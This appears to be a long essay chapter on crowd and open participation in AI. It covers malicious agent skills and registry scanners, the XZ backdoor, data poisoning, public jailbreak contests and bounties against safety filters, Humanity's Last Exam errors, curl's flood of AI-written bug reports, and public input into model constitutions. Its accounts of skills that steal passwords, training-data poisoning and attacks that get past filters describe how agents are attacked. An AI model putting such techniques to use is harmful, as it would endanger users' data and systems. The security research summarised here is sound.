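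The simulations of Gauntlet compared an ordinary participant with one who processed twice as much data and one who had fallen three steps behind. The ratings separated the three correctly, but the simulations did not test deliberate sabotage. Covenant-72B's respectable benchmark scores are good evidence that nobody wrecked the model, but they can't rule out a backdoor.

Participants also have to trust the validator, even though they don't need to trust each other. In the smaller run, the validator with the largest stake chose which updates to combine and supplied the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. The designers said later versions could distribute these jobs, but until then the network depends heavily on one party.

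### How many skills are malicious?

A bad skill can do harm as soon as one person installs it, whereas the effect of a bad update also depends on everyone else's updates. The agent follows the skill's instructions and runs its scripts with the user's access to files, passwords and the internet. Published estimates of the share of bad skills range from a fraction of 1% to 70%, largely because researchers count different things.

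A user might reasonably worry about a skill that uses a password to upload reports to a company's server for three reasons. The skill is malicious if its author designed it to send the password to a thief. It is vulnerable if its author carelessly made it print the password where an attacker might find it. Even if it works perfectly, it has extensive access, because it can read files, use a password and reach the internet. Of these three, only malice is evidence of how many contributors are hostile.

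Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the strictest count of malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They found suspicious patterns in 4,287 of the 98,380 skills they collected from two registries in January 2026. They ran these 4,287 in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. One skill, presented as a calculator, gave an outsider control of the user's computer. A single party had made over half of the 157, mostly by imitating known brands.

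This figure is a lower bound. The researchers also read a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that would have taken several sessions to become apparent. If the rest were similar, the container tests missed about 80 attacks. The estimate also excludes any attack the initial search did not flag.

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to trace how a skill's instructions, settings and code fit together, because each file can look harmless by itself. The program flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and a manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious. The registries had not yet responded to the researchers' reports.

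The security company Snyk looked mainly at ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills there, a much higher share than the larger studies found. Their scan included skills that ClawHub had already removed, and it took place during a wave of attacks in which one party published more than 40 similar skills. They did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

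*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured intent, risk and access separately on the same skills. An AI model read each skill and scored it for malice. About a third of the skills with any sign of malice were hacking tools that their developers openly presented as such, and which also have legitimate uses in security testing. Some of the researchers work for the company that runs the scanner they used. When they scanned 89 skills again, 16% of the verdicts changed.

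| Study | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | Malicious on manual review | 400 (0.27%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious on manual review | 76 (1.9%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Malicious or suspicious according to an AI model | 338 (5.4%) |
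| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical issue flagged by a scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | At least a medium level of risk, or a specific risky feature | 3,089 (49%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Able to do something powerful, such as run system commands | 4,431 (70%) |

These categories are easy to confuse. In the technical report, 1,467 is the number of skills with any security issue, about 19 times the number Snyk had confirmed as malicious. But Snyk announced "1467 Malicious Payloads" on its blog, and Wang and colleagues repeated the figure.

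The strict counts give a better estimate of how many skills come from hostile contributors, probably well under 1% outside a wave of attacks. The broader counts are still useful for deciding what to install. Pandey and colleagues found 1,306 skills that showed no sign of malice but had a high or critical level of risk, four times the number of malicious and suspicious skills at those levels. An attacker who took over one of these skills, or fed it a deceptive web page, could do a lot of harm with the access it already has.

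### What the registries' scanners let through

Registries scan skills for security problems and show users the results. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) compared these results in a study of 238,180 skills. On ClawHub, 64% of the scanned skills passed a check by the malware service VirusTotal, and 58% passed OpenClaw's own scanner. On another registry, skills.sh, 86% to 96% passed, depending on which of three scanners checked them.

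Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag. The researchers compared verdicts on 27,111 skills on skills.sh from the registry's three scanners and two more that they ran themselves. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33. Nearly three quarters of the flagged skills failed only one scanner.

Most of these alarms were probably false. When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner raises far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 200 of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 180 malicious skills and 4,990 harmless ones, so about 3.5% of its alarms would be correct.

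Holzbauer and colleagues reassessed flagged skills by looking at the software project around each one. A skill that probes a network for weaknesses looks suspicious alone but makes sense inside a security-testing project. Of 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage applies only to skills already under suspicion, so it isn't an estimate for the whole registry. The method could also clear a malicious skill if its author had built a convincing project around it.

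The number of malicious skills that the scanners have cleared is harder to determine. Eight of the 76 that Snyk confirmed were still on ClawHub when Snyk published its report in February 2026. They had not necessarily passed a scan, because a registry can display a warning and leave the skill available. Calculating a miss rate would require a large set of skills independently confirmed as malicious or benign, and Holzbauer and colleagues found no such public dataset.

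A skill can also change after it passes. Some registries only link to copies on the code-hosting site GitHub. If an author abandons an account name there, a stranger may be able to register it and replace the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills vulnerable to this, one of which had over 2,000 downloads. They reserved the account names to protect users. A registry can avoid this problem by hosting a fixed copy of each skill, but many skills also download other software when they run. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of the skills that depended on outside software had at least one component with no exact version specified.

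### The price of screening

Stricter screening would stop some attacks, but it would also slow down or turn away honest contributors. If ClawHub had blocked everything that OpenClaw's scanner flagged, it would have lost 42% of the scanned skills. If skills.sh had blocked only the skills that all five scanners flagged, it would have removed about one in 800 and probably missed most of the malicious ones.

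Snyk recommends holding back skills with critical findings until a person has reviewed them. For the 3,984 skills in its study, that would mean 534 reviews, or about 134 hours at 15 minutes each. If the same share of the roughly two million public skills needed review, it would take 67,000 hours. Automatic checks are much cheaper. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill on their analysis of surrounding projects, so checking two million skills would cost around $20,000. A registry could use a check like this to decide which skills a person should read first.

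Users can also limit the damage from whatever gets through by running an agent in an isolated environment, giving it only the access a task needs, and requiring confirmation before it does anything risky. Hu and colleagues recommend similar measures against backdoors, because stopping a dangerous command is easier than finding every possible trigger. But the skill format does little to help. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but this list lets the agent use them without asking and does not block any others. Only 13% of the skills that Pandey and colleagues could check had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do.

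Closed development avoids some of the risks of open participation. A company that trains a model in its own data centre does not combine updates from strangers, and it can vet its staff. But it usually trains on data from the same public web. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites research showing that an attacker could poison some 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the public image dataset LAION-400M, for about $60. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers collect from Wikipedia. They add that companies often buy post-training data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

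Companies also depend on outside code. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that about three quarters of the malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, reached users. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can load skills from the same public registries as other agents. A closed developer therefore faces many of the same attacks on its data and components as an open project, though it has more money to spend on screening and can keep its filters secret.

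An open project has an advantage after someone discovers an attack. Marin publishes its data recipe and intermediate checkpoints, so anyone with enough computing power could search the data for a newly discovered poison and test when the model began to respond to it. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the company to investigate.

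## Can outsiders find the faults that developers miss?

Raymond's claim that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow has been tested longest in software. Two well-known software cases suggest that who actually looks for faults matters more than how many people could look.

### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

In April 2014 Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon announced a fault that they had found separately in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for much of the web. The fault, known as Heartbleed, let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A contributor had introduced it by accident at the end of 2011, a reviewer had missed it, and nobody reported it for two years. Millions of people relied on OpenSSL, but it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Raymond replied that in this case there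 had been no eyeballs. That defends his theory but makes it less useful, because people who install a program can't easily tell how many others have read its code.

The second case was sabotage. XZ Utils compresses files on most Linux systems, and for years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in helpful changes and gradually earned the right to publish releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could give an attacker control of a computer through SSH, the usual way to log in to a server remotely. Someone reading the public repository would have noticed nothing wrong. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that most of the malicious code was there, disguised as compressed test files, while another part was only in the packaged releases.

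Andres Freund, a database developer, found the xz backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described noticing over several weeks that logins on a test version of Debian Linux used too much processor time. He traced the problem to the compression library and published his findings on 29 March, before most Linux systems had received the compromised versions. In a reply that day, Delalande (2024) hoped for extra checks on recent Linux kernel changes involving the person linked to the backdoor.

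Both defenders and critics of open code can cite this case. The attacker got in because the project was short of help and accepted it from a stranger. But Freund could trace a slow login through every layer of the system, whereas a customer of a closed product could only have reported the problem and waited. Even so, the backdoor might still be there if it hadn't slowed anything down.

### An exam by a thousand authors

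Outsiders can also look for the limits of an AI model by writing questions that it gets wrong. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised the best-known attempt, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its nearly 1,000 credited contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They could also become co-authors of the paper.

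Each question needed a short, clear answer that a web search would not quickly reveal. The organisers tested every submission on leading models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), people made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Experts then reviewed these questions. According to Scale AI, the first public release had 3,000 questions, which the organisers later cut to 2,500.

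Like the filter that produced ImageNet-Hard, this filter lets through questions with wrong answers as well as difficult ones. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers, nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed, making up about 27% of the 13,000 that got through. Reviewers then had to catch them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy fully.

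Outsiders found errors in the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search scientific papers, found some of the chemistry and biology questions puzzling, then checked 321 of them with its own software and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers ran their own check and estimated an error rate of 18% on a similar set, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's.

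*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. The roughly three quarters that were not accepted unchanged did not necessarily have wrong answers, since the defects also included missing assumptions and garbled notation. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the set.

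When the exam came out in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the top score, 8.3%. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, and much stronger models have appeared since. If a quarter of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 75%. A score above that on the original exam may mean that the model has learned to reproduce the wrong official answers.

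### Attacks by invitation

Other public tests ask people to make a model break its rules. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models in August 2023. The organisers published their analysis the following year. By then the companies were offering newer models, so it is hard to connect the event to any particular fix.

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to violate their instructions, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers turned the strongest attacks into a test for later models. Such a test may be the most useful result of a public contest, because developers can rerun it whenever they change their systems.

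Anthropic's bounties show more clearly what a developer changed. In 2024 it invited people to attack a set of filters meant to stop its model from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found none. But the filters also refused a great many harmless requests, which made them harder to get past.

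Anthropic rebuilt the filters to refuse less and opened them to the public for a week in February 2025. This round was a better test because the filters were closer to something people would be willing to use. This time 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got through all eight levels, one by using the same method on every level, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That May, it deployed a version of the filters with Claude Opus 4.

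### Where to send a flaw

Someone who finds a fault outside such an event may have nowhere to report it. Companies' terms of service often forbid the testing that would reveal it, and OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded problems with the content of the model's answers. A researcher may therefore tell one company and leave the others exposed, post the fault on social media, or keep quiet.

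In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and more than 30 colleagues proposed a system for outside researchers to report flaws in AI, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. A researcher would fill in a standard form giving the version of the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the harm it might do. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer it might concern, since different companies' models often have the same weaknesses.

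The legal promise is the strongest part of the proposal, because it requires little from companies and removes a real deterrent. The shared centre would also save researchers from guessing which other models are affected. But someone would have to sort the reports, and a broader definition of a flaw would produce more of them.

Incident databases record harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone and has collected more than 1,000 incidents. Its editors work mostly from news stories, so it misses harm that victims never noticed, companies kept quiet or journalists didn't cover. News stories seldom include the technical records an engineer would need to find the cause.

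The database also can't show how risky a system is, because nobody knows how often people used it without harm. If incidents rose from 10 to 100 while use grew from one million tasks to 100 million, the rate of incidents per task would have fallen tenfold, but a reader who saw only the incidents would think the system had become more dangerous. The database is better suited to showing that a type of failure can happen, which still helps a developer who hadn't thought of it.

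### What cheap reports did to curl

Until recently, writing a plausible report took enough work that most people didn't send bad ones. AI removed that barrier, and the curl project has documented the consequences better than any other. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations, maintained by a small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg.

In April 2019 curl began paying $500 to $10,000 for reports of security faults. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports Stenberg's estimate that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, but that only one in 20 or 30 now did. If each report takes an hour to check, the time needed to find one real vulnerability had risen from about six hours to between 20 and 30. One report submitted in May 2025 included convincing output from a debugging tool, but concerned a function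 that curl didn't have. Stenberg tried making submitters declare their use of AI, banning them and shaming them in public. People stopped admitting that they used AI, and anyone banned could open a new account.

In January 2026 the project received seven reports within 16 hours. By then it had received 20 that year, and none of them identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Stenberg ended the bounty on 1 February to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports. LWN's *Stenberg* also quotes him on the mental toll of disproving such reports and on submitters who twisted whatever they found into something critical.

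The junk reports then stopped, though probably not because curl had ended its bounty. On 4 February, Stenberg saw little effect. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that submissions had fallen substantially, but curl had also changed the website it used for reports. In March it moved back, still without rewards, and reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate, but now they were good. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, slightly above the level before AI. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, because many other projects saw the same change.

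The good reports were harder to cope with. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that it could recover. On some days in October, about ten arrived. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI, and that he couldn't ignore them because real vulnerabilities endanger users no matter who finds them.

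Curl's latest response is to make the process more open. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity faults in public, while serious ones stay private. Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help to assess reports and check repairs, and accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the minor faults (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). At the same time, the project became stricter about code. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a limit of two open proposals per contributor, because many people were submitting AI-written changes that they didn't seem to understand.

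Other projects have gone further. In January 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool with public code, said they would automatically close code changes proposed by outsiders. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, began to accept AI-assisted changes only for problems they had already agreed to fix.

The reported faults are often real. AI tools led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In January 2026, OpenSSL, the software that had contained Heartbleed, fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the AI security company Aisle. Some were in code more than 25 years old. An OpenAI model built for security work found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

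An AI system still doesn't reliably judge what it has found. In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl a list of 45 "security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the maintainers classified them:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

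So 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing, a far higher share than among the reports that led curl to end its bounty. Two weeks after the list arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. For curl in 2026, anyone can find bugs easily, but too few people understand the program well enough to decide what to do about them. Torvalds had told Raymond the opposite, that finding a problem is harder than fixing it.

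### Contests in alignment research

Organisers have also asked crowds for ideas about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, described a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and tampers with the camera so that it still appears to be there. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train the system to report what it knows when its trainers can reward only answers that look right to them.

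The center offered prizes in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The judges tested each proposal by trying to think of a situation in which it would fail, which requires an expert's time but no computing. They were pleased with the quality of the entries and learned some new tricks and counterexamples. But most entries explored approaches that the center had already considered, many resembled each other, and none solved the problem. The contest was an inexpensive way for a small organisation to find talented people, but it produced rather few new ideas for the money.

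The Inverse Scaling Prize, which also began in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could check an entry by running it on models of several sizes. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no entry met the standard for a higher prize. Entrants had found real weaknesses, though some disappeared as models grew. When Google researchers tried the 11 tasks on larger models, performance on six of them fell and then rose again, and only four kept getting worse.

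Open platforms have tried to make this kind of work continuous. AI Safety Ideas, a website from 2022, let anyone post research ideas. Its organisers planned to let others test those ideas and to let funders offer bounties for results. One early reader objected that the ideas on the site came from a single school of thought and might put off people who saw the dangers differently. The organisers agreed and hoped new features would help. They had also pointed out that the field lacked evidence about which safety projects worked. Without that evidence, a platform can rank ideas only by how promising its users find them.

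### Why speed records suit a crowd better

A stranger's entry in the NanoGPT speedrun costs a few dollars to judge, and the result is a number. The prize for eliciting latent knowledge had no such number, so its judges had to read and think about every proposal. Safety research also has to deal with failures that are too rare for a short test to reveal. If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is

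(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If testers see no failures in *n* random conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be one in 100,000, which would mean 10,000 failures in a billion conversations. Deliberate attackers find faults faster than random use does, but nobody can calculate how much faster.

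Ordinary tests can miss even fairly common failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that are easy for people. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all four questions in a closely related group right only 86% of the time.

Outsiders often lack the access they need to test a model. They usually reach a closed model through a chat window or a paid API, without its weights, training data or records of past failures, and they can't reach unreleased models at all. OpenAI limits its strongest security model to approved customers. Outsiders who find a fault may also be unable to share it. Speedrunners build on each other's work because every record is public, but someone who finds a way to get weapons advice from a model should tell the developer and few other people, so the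 next tester may spend weeks finding it again.

Supporters of outside testing reply that independent critics are most valuable under these conditions. When no score can be trusted, somebody has to question the scores, as FutureHouse did with an exam that laboratories were already quoting. Rare failures turn up in situations that a developer didn't plan for, and Freund found the XZ backdoor while working on something else. Companies choose to limit access, and a company that picks its own testers can pick the ones least likely to embarrass it. Confidential reporting can deal with dangerous findings without excluding the people who make them.

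The evidence is a good argument for independent reviewers, but a weaker one for large numbers of them. One engineer caught the XZ backdoor, and a small team audited the chemistry and biology questions. They had skill, time and something to inspect. A larger crowd is more likely to include such people, but it also sends in more reports for someone to read, and few users volunteer to pay for that work. During curl's July pause, Stenberg kept supporting paying customers, but *What the bliss taught us* (2026) records that no worried companies signed a contract as a result.

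## Can the public decide how an AI should behave?

Most people agree that a program shouldn't leak passwords, so curl's maintainers could usually tell a real fault from a false alarm. People disagree much more about whether a chatbot should write erotica or argue for a political party. Staff at AI companies normally decide such questions, but since 2023 several projects have asked members of the public and tried to make a model follow their answers.

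A project of this kind involves five tasks:

1. Choose the participants.
2. Collect their views, as written statements, votes or rankings of sample answers.
3. Combine the views into one result.
4. Turn that result into written rules or training data.
5. Check whether the model now behaves differently.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, carried out all five. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a list of written principles called a constitution. The model writes pairs of answers, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely. The experiment replaced the company's list with one from the public.

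For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements.

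Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and any they could not train the chatbot to follow. For instance, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That left 275 statements.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. To score each statement, the organisers multiplied the levels of agreement in the two groups:

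score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 86% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees with another statement but only 60% of the smaller group do, its overall support is also about 86%, but it scores only 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60. The rule therefore favours statements with high support in both groups over statements that one group supports much more than the other.

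The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Each person voted on only part of the list, so an average statement received at most about 140 votes. If 85% of each group truly agreed with such a statement, its expected score would be right at the cut-off. The margin of error would be about 0.1, so some borderline statements must have passed or failed by chance.

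After merging similar statements, the organisers reworded them as 75 instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly." About half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's list. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. But the public list had no close match for Anthropic's principles about avoiding medical advice and keeping answers suitable for children, and voting can't supply a safeguard that nobody proposes.

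Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two scored within half a point of each other on tests of knowledge and school mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The raters seem to have slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's own constitution for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons, though the paper labels this score inconsistently.

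The clearest difference was in social bias. One test measures how often a model falls back on a stereotype when a question gives too little information to answer. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories. It also matched Americans' political opinions less well, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. Declining more often may also explain part of the lower bias, since "there isn't enough information" is the correct answer to those questions. With only one model per constitution, some of these differences could be due to chance.

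### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI first funded outside experiments, choosing ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants for grants of $100,000. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found opinions changing often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single survey may soon be out of date. One team found guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike supported, even on vaccine information. However, its sessions always included a few people who strongly objected to any limits on what an AI could answer, and a majority vote overruled them.

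OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the company's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The study had about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

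People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as it did in a later study, random guessing would have agreed with people 50% of the time. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preferences. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

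To turn these disagreements into proposals, a researcher read through the responses and suggested changes, while an automated system separately looked for changes that would bring the rankings closer together. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated system missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists these outcomes:

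| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted as a clarification |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected because of the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until safeguards were ready |

The adopted change mostly spelled out something the Model Spec already allowed, while the other two would have changed the model's behavior. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman presented this as treating adults like adults, and that competitors already offered sexual chatbots. The public wanted this change and OpenAI had a commercial interest in it, so it's hard to tell how much the survey mattered.

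The later study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), tried to capture people's reasons as well as their choices. It released about 15,000 criteria, written or rated by participants in the 2025 study, for good answers to 986 prompts, along with a shorter version containing up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Given a pair of answers, individuals preferred the one that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they predict the group's overall preferences better than an individual's.

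### When majorities go in a circle

Combining preferences can fail even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which party has the better tax plan, and three equally large groups rank its possible responses:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Give a verdict | Present both sides | Decline |
| Balanced | Present both sides | Decline | Give a verdict |
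| Wary | Decline | Give a verdict | Present both sides |

The Wary group would prefer the chatbot to stay out of politics, but thinks that if it must answer, a plain verdict is less misleading than a false balance. Two of the three groups prefer a verdict to both sides, two prefer both sides to declining, and two prefer declining to a verdict. So whichever option the chatbot takes, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

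The organiser can then decide the winner by setting the order of the votes. If the first vote is between giving a verdict and giving both sides, giving a verdict wins but then loses to declining. If the first vote is between giving both sides and declining, giving both sides wins but then loses to giving a verdict. If the first vote is between declining and giving a verdict, declining wins but then loses to giving both sides.

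Polis avoids this circle by asking people whether they agree with each statement instead of asking them to rank the statements. Suppose each group agrees with its best and middle options and disagrees with its worst. Every option then has 67% support overall, but also one group in which nobody agrees with it. Multiplying the three groups' levels of agreement therefore gives 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 for every option, so all three statements fail and the constitution contains no rule about tax plans.

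This is a reasonable way to find common ground, since it avoids written rules that any group rejects. But users will still ask about tax plans, and the model's other principles and the rest of its training will determine how it responds. Nobody will have voted on that response, and the disagreement will be hidden in the model's behaviour.

Similarly, in the Anthropic experiment, one statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won over both groups, so the constitution took no position. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation across the statements as a whole, but many of them were about honesty, respect or helpfulness, which few people oppose. People can agree on these values and still disagree about what a chatbot should do when an honest answer would hurt someone.

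Filtering out conflicting criteria doesn't always work either. One prompt in OpenAI's later study came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the supposedly compatible criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many people would consider an opinion.

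### Counting how much people care

An ordinary vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Quadratic voting is meant to correct this by giving people tokens to exchange for votes. The number of tokens needed is the square of the number of votes for an option, so one vote takes 1 token, two take 4 and three take 9. With 100 tokens, a person can cast ten votes for one option or five for each of four options. Ten people who care about only one option can therefore give it as many votes as 20 people who spread their tokens evenly across four options.

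A team led from Penn State University tested this method with a grant from OpenAI's programme. In *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), 177 people discussed how an image generator should respond to "A nurse helping a CEO", a request that tends to produce a female nurse and a male chief executive. One round involved people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and the other involved blind people in the United States. They divided tokens between four options:

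- keep the model as it was
- use more information about the user
- track the user's preferences and apply them
- add tags to the request

The researchers tested four voting systems, combining quadratic or ranked voting with equal or unequal voting power. The voting method made a statistically significant difference only in the first round, where quadratic voters gave less support to using more information about the user. The blind participants favoured tags under three of the four systems, while the other group gave the largest average share of tokens to tracking preferences under all four. Who voted seems to have mattered more than the voting system, though each system had only 18 to 27 voters per round, too few to be sure.

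Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than ranked voting, but lower on civil liberties and participatory democracy. Sharma and colleagues warn that quadratic voting could give small groups too much influence. The study measured votes and opinions of the process, not changes to the image generator. One disabled participant doubted that developers would act on the result, given commercial pressure and the work involved.

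### Who is missing, and who can overrule them

Selection bias limits these exercises more than sample size does, although critics often point out that a thousand people cannot represent everyone who uses an AI system. A truly random sample of 1,000 gives percentages accurate to within about three points, even for the world's population. But Anthropic's sample excluded everyone outside the United States, and OpenAI's excluded anyone who couldn't read English. Some of the grant teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which made them more supportive of what models did.

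Huang and colleagues reply that organisers should state which public they are consulting and not claim to speak for anyone else. They recommend adapting the process to other languages and cultures, and spending more time on teaching where people know little about AI. Researchers can recruit more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries for a dataset called PRISM, although that is only 20 people per country on average.

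Majorities may also choose harmful rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the Anthropic experiment amounted to a kind of majority rule. The organisers reply that multiplying agreement across groups protects against this. It does protect a large group with distinctive opinions, but does much less for a small minority scattered across both groups. If a rule harms 2% of each group and everyone else likes it, it scores 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96 and passes easily.

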